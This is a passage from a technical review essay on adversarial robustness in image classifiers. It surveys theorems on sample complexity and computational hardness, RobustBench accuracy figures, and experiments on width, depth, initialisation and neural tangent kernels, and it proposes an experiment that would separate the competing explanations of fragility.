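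However, the theorem requires separation between all possible inputs, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that very similar images from different classes must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. In high dimension this is weak evidence, because a sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also be separated. By a rough calculation that is in neither paper, if 60,000 inputs have 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two from opposite classes differ by about 4 in some feature. That is about 70 times the perturbation of 0.06, yet no classifier is both accurate and robust on that distribution. Separation in a dataset shows only that some function fits those images robustly, and that function could be one that memorises them.

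Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists. People recognise most images in these datasets, and faint perturbations rarely mislead them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, a 2024 study discussed below, relies on this argument, and so do Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn.

The experiments of Yang and colleagues also suggest that current methods fail mainly because they generalise poorly to new images. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 classified 93% of perturbed training images correctly but only 44% of perturbed test images. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.8% in training and 83.5% in testing, compared with 93.8% in testing for an ordinary network.

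On SVHN, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. It was combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output around each example. In one setting, the gap fell from 24 to 6 points. Clean test accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.5% and robust test accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2%, so changing the training method improved both.

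### How many more examples robustness can take

A generalisation gap can also mean there are too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this happens for a very simple data source. Each input is yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate, where the unknown vector θ has length √d and σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4). The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε.

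One training example is enough for accuracy. Multiplying the example by its label gives a vector w, and the sign of w · x classifies a new input x. If d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1, then w · x for a new positive input has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare.

The same classifier fails under attack because w is mostly noise. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, the worst perturbation lowers w · x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 41,000 here, so with ε = 0.25, or 5% of the input's norm, w · x drops by about 10,200 and the classifier does no better than chance. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise from w, so the drop is only about 3,800 and the classifier is robust.

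In general, averaging n examples leaves noise of size σ/√n in each entry of w. To withstand a fixed ε, this noise must be no larger than about 1, the size of θ's own entries, which takes about σ² examples, a number of order √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method does much better. When θ is itself a random normal vector and σ is a certain multiple of d^(1/4), every learning algorithm has a robust error of almost one half if n is below a multiple of

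ε²√d / log d

The bound applies to all algorithms and types of model, including networks of any size. The gap is moderate at realistic dimensions, since √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 390 for a colour photograph at 224 × 224 pixels. More training data removes the problem completely, which it does not do in the example with weak features.

The gap also depends on the kind of data and the choice of model. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second data distribution whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each matching its class slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for clean accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs many more to be robust, on the order of ε²d up to logarithmic factors. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the perturbation and needs no extra examples. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding step to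 an ordinary network made it nearly as robust as the best models of the time against changes of 0.1 per pixel.

The shortage is far worse in a construction from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). The sign of the last coordinate always gives the label, so a linear classifier can have perfect clean accuracy. The other d − 1 coordinates are binary and also determine the label, and a classifier that uses them can be perfectly robust. But the function that maps them to the label is arbitrary, one of 2^(2^(d−1)) possibilities, so the learner would have to discover the correct label for each combination separately. With 21 coordinates, there are about a million combinations.

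Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust learning needs only a modest number of examples when there are fewer possible data sources. Suppose the data source is one of N candidates, each with a robust classifier. A learner can then test all N classifiers on perturbed training examples and keep the best, and the number of examples it needs grows only with log N. For 2^d candidates, it needs on the order of d examples. If a neural network generates the images of each class, the number of examples needed is roughly the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, up to logarithmic factors. Natural images probably have far more regularity than an arbitrary function, so this result counts against the view that robustness takes an impossible amount of data. However, testing every candidate can take exponential time.

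### A robust rule that is too hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task in which this search seems unavoidable. It starts with two distributions of a single number, x. One distribution's values cluster tightly around certain points, and the other's cluster around points in between, so a small distance separates the two sets of values. Yet both distributions have the same averages of x, x², x³ and so on, up to some high power, as a standard normal distribution.

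The construction next uses a secret set of perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space. Along each secret direction, inputs of one class follow the first distribution and inputs of the other class follow the second. Along all other directions, both classes are normally distributed. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify robustly, because the small separations add up across them. Without that knowledge, both classes look like normally distributed noise in almost every direction, and simple averages of the data do not reveal the secret directions.

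One extra coordinate, which equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, makes the task easy for ordinary learning. A linear classifier that uses only this coordinate is perfectly accurate on clean inputs, but a perturbation slightly larger than ρ can erase the difference between the classes. To withstand such perturbations, a learner has to find the secret directions.

The hardness proof concerns statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. They can query the average of any bounded function of an input and its label, and each answer has a small error. Gradient descent fits this description because the gradient of the loss is an average over examples. Logistic regression and most other standard methods also fit it. Every such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d to find a robust classifier, even if the answers are extremely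 precise. With unlimited computation, a number of examples proportional to d would be enough.

The result needs no unproven assumption within this model of computation, but extending it to all efficient algorithms, including those outside the model such as nearest-neighbour classification, does. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the only known efficient algorithms that beat exponential lower bounds of this kind solve linear equations over finite number systems, and these algorithms are of no use here. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption and enlarged the perturbations. In the earlier task, the inputs have norm of about √d and the robust classifier withstands perturbations of roughly constant length, which is close to 1/√d of the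 input norm. In the later task, a robust classifier withstands perturbations comparable in size to the inputs.

Both tasks were designed to hide the robust rule, and nothing suggests that a robust rule for images is hidden in the same way. Bubeck and colleagues name the most important open question for their thesis as whether learning a robust rule is also computationally hard for natural distributions. Human vision shows that a robust rule for images can feasibly be computed once it is known, but not that an algorithm can feasibly learn one from a labelled dataset.

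### Accuracy of the leading robust classifiers

Most researchers compare robust image classifiers on a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, which tests each model with a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack. Some of these attacks use the network's gradients, and others use only its outputs. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. In April 2026, the top RobustBench model on CIFAR-10 was from 2024, and the top model on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was from 2023. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the top scores for smaller perturbations and for ImageNet, and compares all the robust models with ordinary ones.

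| Dataset | Perturbation (share of a typical image's norm) | Clean accuracy of leading robust model | Its accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 1.7% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 6% | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 6% | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | about 3% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

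The scores for ImageNet and for the smallest perturbations may be too high. Both come from models that use MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 6%, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%, which is why RobustBench ranks it second.

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the two often have different architectures. For 90 of the 186 robust models, Bunzel found the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the smaller perturbations, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 with the larger ones, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These figures may still understate the loss, because the ordinary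 ImageNet networks used older training recipes and about a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 with the larger perturbations had extra training data.

Robust models have improved a great deal since the theorems of 2018. Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they described as the best published result at the time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0%. Progress on the leaderboard then appears to stop, but Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024, so the pause could be due to either a lack of new entries or a real limit.

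*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which produced the current CIFAR-10 leader, does point to a limit. Its experiments varied computation, model size and synthetic data. More computation and better synthetic images both raised robust accuracy, but the fitted curves levelled off below 100%. People who were shown the perturbed images that the best network misclassified also got many of them wrong. Some perturbations of 6% evidently make a tiny image unrecognisable, even though they never turn it into a known image of another class.

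### What the remaining gap can show

The gap in clean accuracy measures how much accuracy present methods lose by making a network robust. The gap alone can't establish why they lose it, because all four claims predict a gap. The part of the gap that has already closed is more informative, because any loss that better training or more data removed was avoidable.

Clean and robust accuracy rose together in two comparisons of robust ImageNet models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested the models on 1,000 images with perturbations of about 3%. Two were Swin-B vision transformers with 87.8 million parameters each. The 2022 model had a clean accuracy of 75.3% and a robust accuracy of 38.8%, while the 2024 model reached 79.1% and 53.1%, so the architecture allowed much better results than the 2022 model achieved. In another family of transformers,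 growing from 26 to 104 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 43.1% to 49.6% and clean accuracy from 74.5% to 75.8%.

The gap in robust accuracy is also partly due to the test itself. If people cannot recognise some of the perturbed images, no classifier should be expected to. This supports the claim that no classifier is perfectly robust to perturbations of 6% on CIFAR-10, but only because the perturbation sometimes destroys the evidence for the true class. Such images may also explain part of the loss in clean accuracy, since adversarial training teaches a network to give the original label to images that no longer show the object.

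### What would decide between the claims

The claim that no accurate and robust classifier exists is the easiest to test. Researchers could show people images with perturbations of different sizes, without a time limit, and record how often they recognise the images. At any perturbation size where people succeed, a robust classifier exists, whatever the distances between images in the dataset. The test would have to use attacks on many different networks, because an image that fools one network may be no harder than usual for a person to recognise.

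One can test the claim about data by keeping the training method fixed and adding real examples. If robust accuracy keeps rising long after clean accuracy has levelled off, a shortage of examples is limiting robustness. Schmidt and colleagues saw this pattern on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the scaling curves suggest that more synthetic images of current quality would not close the whole gap, but synthetic images may lack information that real ones would add.

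If a new method improves accuracy on both clean and perturbed images with the same data and architecture, earlier training failed to find a better classifier. The two Swin-B networks come close to such a test, although they may differ in more than the training method. A network that matched the best ordinary model on clean images and people on perturbed ones would show that, for its dataset, the existing data and feasible computation are enough to achieve both.

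Establishing the claim about computation requires a hardness proof, because a failed search in an experiment never proves that a faster search is impossible. The proof must apply to a distribution that resembles real images, and Bubeck and colleagues observe that there is no agreement on what such a distribution looks like.

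## Whether the theorems describe networks as they are trained

Practical image classifiers have many layers, and training changes what their neurons respond to. Most of the theorems assume a single hidden layer, and those on lazy training also assume that its weights barely move. Several require nearly perpendicular inputs or clusters. Only the random starting weights are close to common practice. These mismatches matter only if they affect robustness. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by changing a network's width, depth, starting weights or training method and measuring how sensitive the trained network is to perturbations.

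### Width and attacks that fail

A successful attack proves that a network is fragile, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper limit on the true value. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suggest that failed attacks might explain why studies disagree about whether wide networks are more or less robust. A gradient attack can fail because its step size is badly chosen or because the gradient of the loss is uninformative. Earlier experiments that found wide networks more robust had used projected gradient descent without checking for such failures.

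Gupta and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10. They built each type at ten widths with a fixed depth and used ordinary training for 1,000 epochs. They then attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent at a range of perturbation sizes, and again with AutoAttack. They also used a diagnostic tool to check for six indicators of attack failure, and found none. In all three types, wide networks made clearly fewer errors under attack than narrow ones, even where extra width no longer improved clean accuracy much.

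They also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant from the largest gradient they could find near the test images. For the fully connected and residual networks, lower estimates were associated with higher robust accuracy. An upper bound computed layer by layer was too loose to show any such pattern.

These results agree with the law of robustness, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of parameters. For each network, Gupta and colleagues kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, so networks of different widths may have been trained for different lengths of time. Training time can itself affect robustness, as the U-shaped risk curves in regression show.

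In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied a form of adversarial training in which a parameter λ sets how strongly training favours stable predictions over clean accuracy. With the same λ, wider networks were more accurate on clean images but their predictions were less stable under perturbation, so their overall robustness could be worse. Wu and colleagues propose increasing λ for wider networks. Their finding is compatible with that of Gupta and colleagues, who used ordinary training, but it means that comparisons of width under adversarial training depend on the choice of λ.

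### Depth and the scale of the starting weights

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the conflicting theories of width and depth. They measured the average of |∇f(x) · δ| over inputs x and random perturbations δ within a given radius. Because the perturbations are random and not chosen by an attack, this measures average stability rather than worst-case robustness.

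The measure is more informative than a test with random noise because it uses only the linear approximation. For a network with one output, it is exactly proportional to the average length of the gradient, so it ranks networks by that length. The factor is about 0.8/√d times the radius. But the measure does not divide the gradient by the size of the output, so it can't show how far an input is from a change of prediction.

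Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10 layers. At every depth, the average change in output first rose with width and then fell. Their upper bound for L layers has the same shape. Ignoring constants, it contains the term

√(L³m) · exp(−m/L³)

which peaks at a width of L³/2, or 500 neurons for ten layers. The number of training examples n does not appear, so the peak does not mark the point where parameters begin to outnumber examples.

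For very wide networks, the bound tends to a constant, whereas Wu and colleagues' theoretical bound, converted to the same measure, grows like √(mL). Both are upper limits, so they are consistent, and the smaller one is more informative. The perturbation in Wang and colleagues' theorem is of order 1/√d at every width the theorem covers, so this result also gives no reason to expect wider lazy networks to be more fragile.

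Deeper networks had larger average changes in output with He initialisation, where the variance of each starting weight is 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, but smaller changes with LeCun initialisation, which halves that variance. In the bound for very wide networks, going from 2 to 10 layers with LeCun initialisation reduces the average change by a factor of 16. However, the untrained network's output shrinks by the same factor, so its predictions are no harder to flip. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the loss of signal makes deep networks with this initialisation difficult to train.

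They then compared lazy and non-lazy training in two-layer networks. To confirm which regime each network was in, they divided the distance its weights moved by their starting norm. Under He initialisation this ratio was small and fell as the width grew. For non-lazy training, they drew every initial weight from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1/m², where m is the width. At a width of 1,024 that is about 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.05 for the first layer under He initialisation. The weights then moved much further relative to their starting norm, and the average change in output was much smaller.

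Tiny starting weights both take the network out of the lazy regime and remove its random starting function, and either change could explain the improvement in robustness. Smaller outputs could also explain it, because a network that has not fully learned its task has both small outputs and small gradients.

### Attacks computed before training

Another test of the lazy theory is whether it predicts which perturbations will fool a trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) ran this test in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, using the formula for an infinitely wide network. The formula requires only the architecture and the training data, so an attacker can differentiate it with respect to the input and apply the fast gradient sign method before training starts.

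The experiments tested the method on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, trained on all of MNIST or on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and aeroplanes. Training used full-batch gradient descent for 100,000 epochs, with three random starts for each dataset. The perturbations were 0.3 per pixel for MNIST, about 90% of a typical digit's norm, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, about 6% of the norm. Throughout training, the gradients from the formula pointed in nearly the same direction as the network's own. The precomputed attack was about as effective as a direct attack on the network, and both eventually reduced its accuracy to zero.

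Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the untrained network's output before measuring, and their attack formula contains no starting function. The learned part of a lazy network can therefore be fragile by itself, on real photographs and without deliberately added label noise. So the random starting function, which causes the fragility in Wang and colleagues' theorem, is not the only cause even in the lazy regime. Failed attacks are not a concern here either, because these attacks succeeded.

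The experiment does not show how fragility depends on dimension. For CIFAR-10, 6% of the norm is a little over 3/√d, so the result is consistent with either a threshold of order 1/√d or a constant one. Distinguishing them would require testing images at several resolutions.

### Robust and fragile patterns in real images

The kernel formula can also be used to test an assumption shared by Tsipras and colleagues' example and Li and Li's model of images, that inputs contain some features that survive an attack and others that do not. Tsilivis and Kempe looked for both kinds in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by splitting the fully trained function into one part for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. They measured how well each part classified new images on its own, with and without an attack.

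Parts with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and a few had a recognisable meaning, such as the dominant colour of an image. Many other parts predicted the class but failed under attack, and these looked like noise. The pattern was similar across several fully connected and convolutional kernels. Gradient descent fits the large eigenvalues first, so lazy training tends to learn robust patterns before fragile ones. Early stopping may therefore improve robustness even when the labels contain no noise.

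Keeping only the robust features gave a classifier with some robustness for cars and aeroplanes, but for the ten MNIST digits, Tsilivis and Kempe could not get useful accuracy this way without losing robustness. Real images seem to contain both robust and non-robust features, but the two are harder to separate than in the theoretical models.

### Robustness after the kernel has changed

The starting kernel describes a practical network poorly after training. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tracked the kernel of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, recomputing it from the current weights at each stage. The kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, so training resembled the lazy regime only after the network had learned new features.

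The ordinary networks still had almost no accuracy under perturbations of 4/255 per pixel, about 3% of a typical image's norm. Their weights had moved far enough to change their kernels, so small weight movement cannot be the only cause of fragility. For clustered data, Frei and colleagues' theorem gives another cause, the implicit bias of gradient descent. Small movement may still cause fragility in networks whose weights stay near their initial values.

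Adversarial examples made with the starting kernel also did not fool the fully trained ResNets at all, although they had completely fooled Tsilivis and Kempe's wide two-layer networks. Both kinds of network are vulnerable, but to different perturbations. Loo and colleagues conclude that theories based on the starting kernel may not describe the adversarial examples of practical networks.

To measure how robust each kernel was, the researchers froze it and trained a new model that was linear in the kernel's features. They called this model "centred" because it left out the output of the network that had supplied the kernel. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at 3% of the norm, averaged over three runs.

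| Frozen kernel | Training of the new model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the random start | Ordinary | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| At the random start | Adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| After ordinary training | Ordinary | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| After ordinary training | Adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| After adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| After adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |

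For comparison, adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.6% clean accuracy and 51.8% under attack.

The starting-kernel results are a problem for Gao and colleagues' convergence theorem because it compares the trained network only with the best network near its starting point. A ResNet-18 of ordinary width trained on the starting kernel reached only chance accuracy on clean images, so the best network nearby may be of little use. The theorem requires much wider networks, which might do better.

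The high scores for the learned kernels are less certain. Loo and colleagues warn that projected gradient descent was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against centred ones. One reason it may fail, which they do not discuss, is that a centred model's output can jump as the image changes. The model is a weighted sum of the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its weights, and when a ReLU neuron switches on, the derivative for that neuron's weights jumps from zero to a multiple of the neuron's input. The gradient with respect to the image doesn't include these jumps, so an attack that follows it can miss them. The accuracies of 41.4% and 76.2% should therefore be treated as upper limits until stronger attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, confirm them.

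If the scores do hold up, we need to explain why a network with a fairly robust final kernel is itself so fragile. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network fits most of its data while the kernel is still changing, so its predictions depend mainly on early, fragile kernels. In support of this, by about epoch 30 further linear training added very little to the network's output. This explanation is compatible with Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that robust patterns are learned first, because that finding concerns a single fixed kernel. When the kernel changes, early stopping could avoid the fragile patterns learned at a late stage but keep those learned at an early one.

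### The kernel under adversarial training

Adversarial training leads to a different kernel from ordinary training. Tsilivis and Kempe compared the two in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on MNIST, over 200 epochs. The kernel moved further under adversarial training but stopped changing after a few epochs. Under ordinary training, it kept growing until it was orders of magnitude larger. Adversarial training also put more of the kernel's weight on its 20 largest eigenvalues, the ones associated with robust patterns in fixed kernels.

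Loo and colleagues found that the kernel's main patterns looked like noise at random initialisation but like recognisable objects after adversarial training. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account of feature purification.

A kernel that settles early suggests that linear theory could describe the later part of adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this by replacing their network with its linear approximation at the start, after 25 epochs or after 50 epochs. Adversarial training continued without collapsing but seemed to stagnate, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they made the switch. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels* gives another sign that small changes matter. After ten epochs of adversarial training, a centred model trained on clean images had 62.1% accuracy under attack. Ordinary gradient descent from the same point, again without the earlier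 output, reached only 45.0%, although the kernel changed by just 0.014 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means no similarity. (The uncertainty about attacks on centred models applies here too.)

A year later, *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) cautioned that studying only the early stage is not enough, because the kernel can also change later in adversarial training. It computed kernels after every epoch for three adversarial training methods, separately on clean and perturbed images. A short learning phase followed by lazy training is therefore only an approximation, and its accuracy may depend on the training method.

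### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Widening a network adds parameters but also reduces how far its weights move relative to their starting size. Shrinking the starting weights increases that relative movement but also removes the function the network computes before training. A more decisive experiment would keep the architecture and data fixed and vary four factors independently.

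To vary the starting function, an experiment could subtract the untrained network's output throughout training, so that every network's output starts at zero. In half the runs, it could then add the output of a separate untrained network whose weights never change. This restores a random starting function without affecting how far the trained weights move.

Multiplying a network's centred output by Chizat and colleagues' factor α makes training lazier as α grows, meaning that the weights move less. Dividing the step size by α² keeps the outputs learning at a similar speed. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, used a scale factor of this kind to move VGG-11 and ResNet-18 image networks gradually from lazy training to feature learning.

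**Label noise.** Train on carefully checked labels, and again after replacing, say, 10% of them with random ones.

To account for stopping time, an experiment should save each network at several fixed training losses, and again long after it has fitted every label. Matching networks by loss is fairer than matching them by epoch, because lazy networks may learn more slowly.

With two starting functions, five values of α and two noise levels, the experiment needs 20 networks for each random seed. Different stopping times need no extra training runs. The main explanations predict different results:

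| Proposed cause of fragility | What should restore robustness | Where the effect should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting function | Removing that function | Small weight movement |
| Features of the starting kernel | Letting the weights move further | Zero-output start, clean labels |
| Fitted label noise | Clean labels or early stopping | Late in training |
| Averaging of features by gradient descent | None of the four changes alone | Large weight movement, clean labels |

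Several causes could operate together, so the experiment has to include every combination. For example, Hao and Zhang's theorem predicts that noisy labels make lazy networks fragile even when the starting function has little influence. If averaging is the main cause, finer labels or Min and Vidal's activation function should improve robustness in a further set of runs. Repeating the experiment at a second width, with α adjusted to keep the weight movement the same, would test the effect of the number of parameters.

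The attack must be equally strong against every network. AutoAttack and the checks that Gupta and colleagues used are a good starting point, but linearised networks also need an attack designed for their jumps. The experiment should measure the smallest successful perturbation as a fraction of the input's norm, at several image resolutions, to show whether it shrinks like 1/√d. Lazy networks are also much less accurate on photographs, so comparing all the networks on images that each of them classifies correctly would keep the difference in accuracy from looking like a difference in robustness.

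Weight movement is an incomplete measure of what a network has learned. Chou and colleagues found that changes in "manifold capacity" tracked feature learning better than conventional measures. Manifold capacity describes how few dimensions are needed, on average, to separate the classes in a network's last layer. Recording it would show whether two networks whose weights moved equally far had learned equally useful features. It can't replace the attack, because classes that are easy to separate on average may still lie close together in the worst direction.

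Existing results cover some of the combinations. Tsilivis and Kempe's networks, trained with clean labels, little weight movement and the starting function subtracted, failed under perturbations of 6% of the norm. Loo and colleagues' ordinary networks, whose weights moved a lot, failed at 3%. Neither subtracting the starting function nor leaving the lazy regime was enough to make the networks robust on these images. But the two experiments used different architectures and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much each change helps or whether the remaining fragility has the same cause in both.
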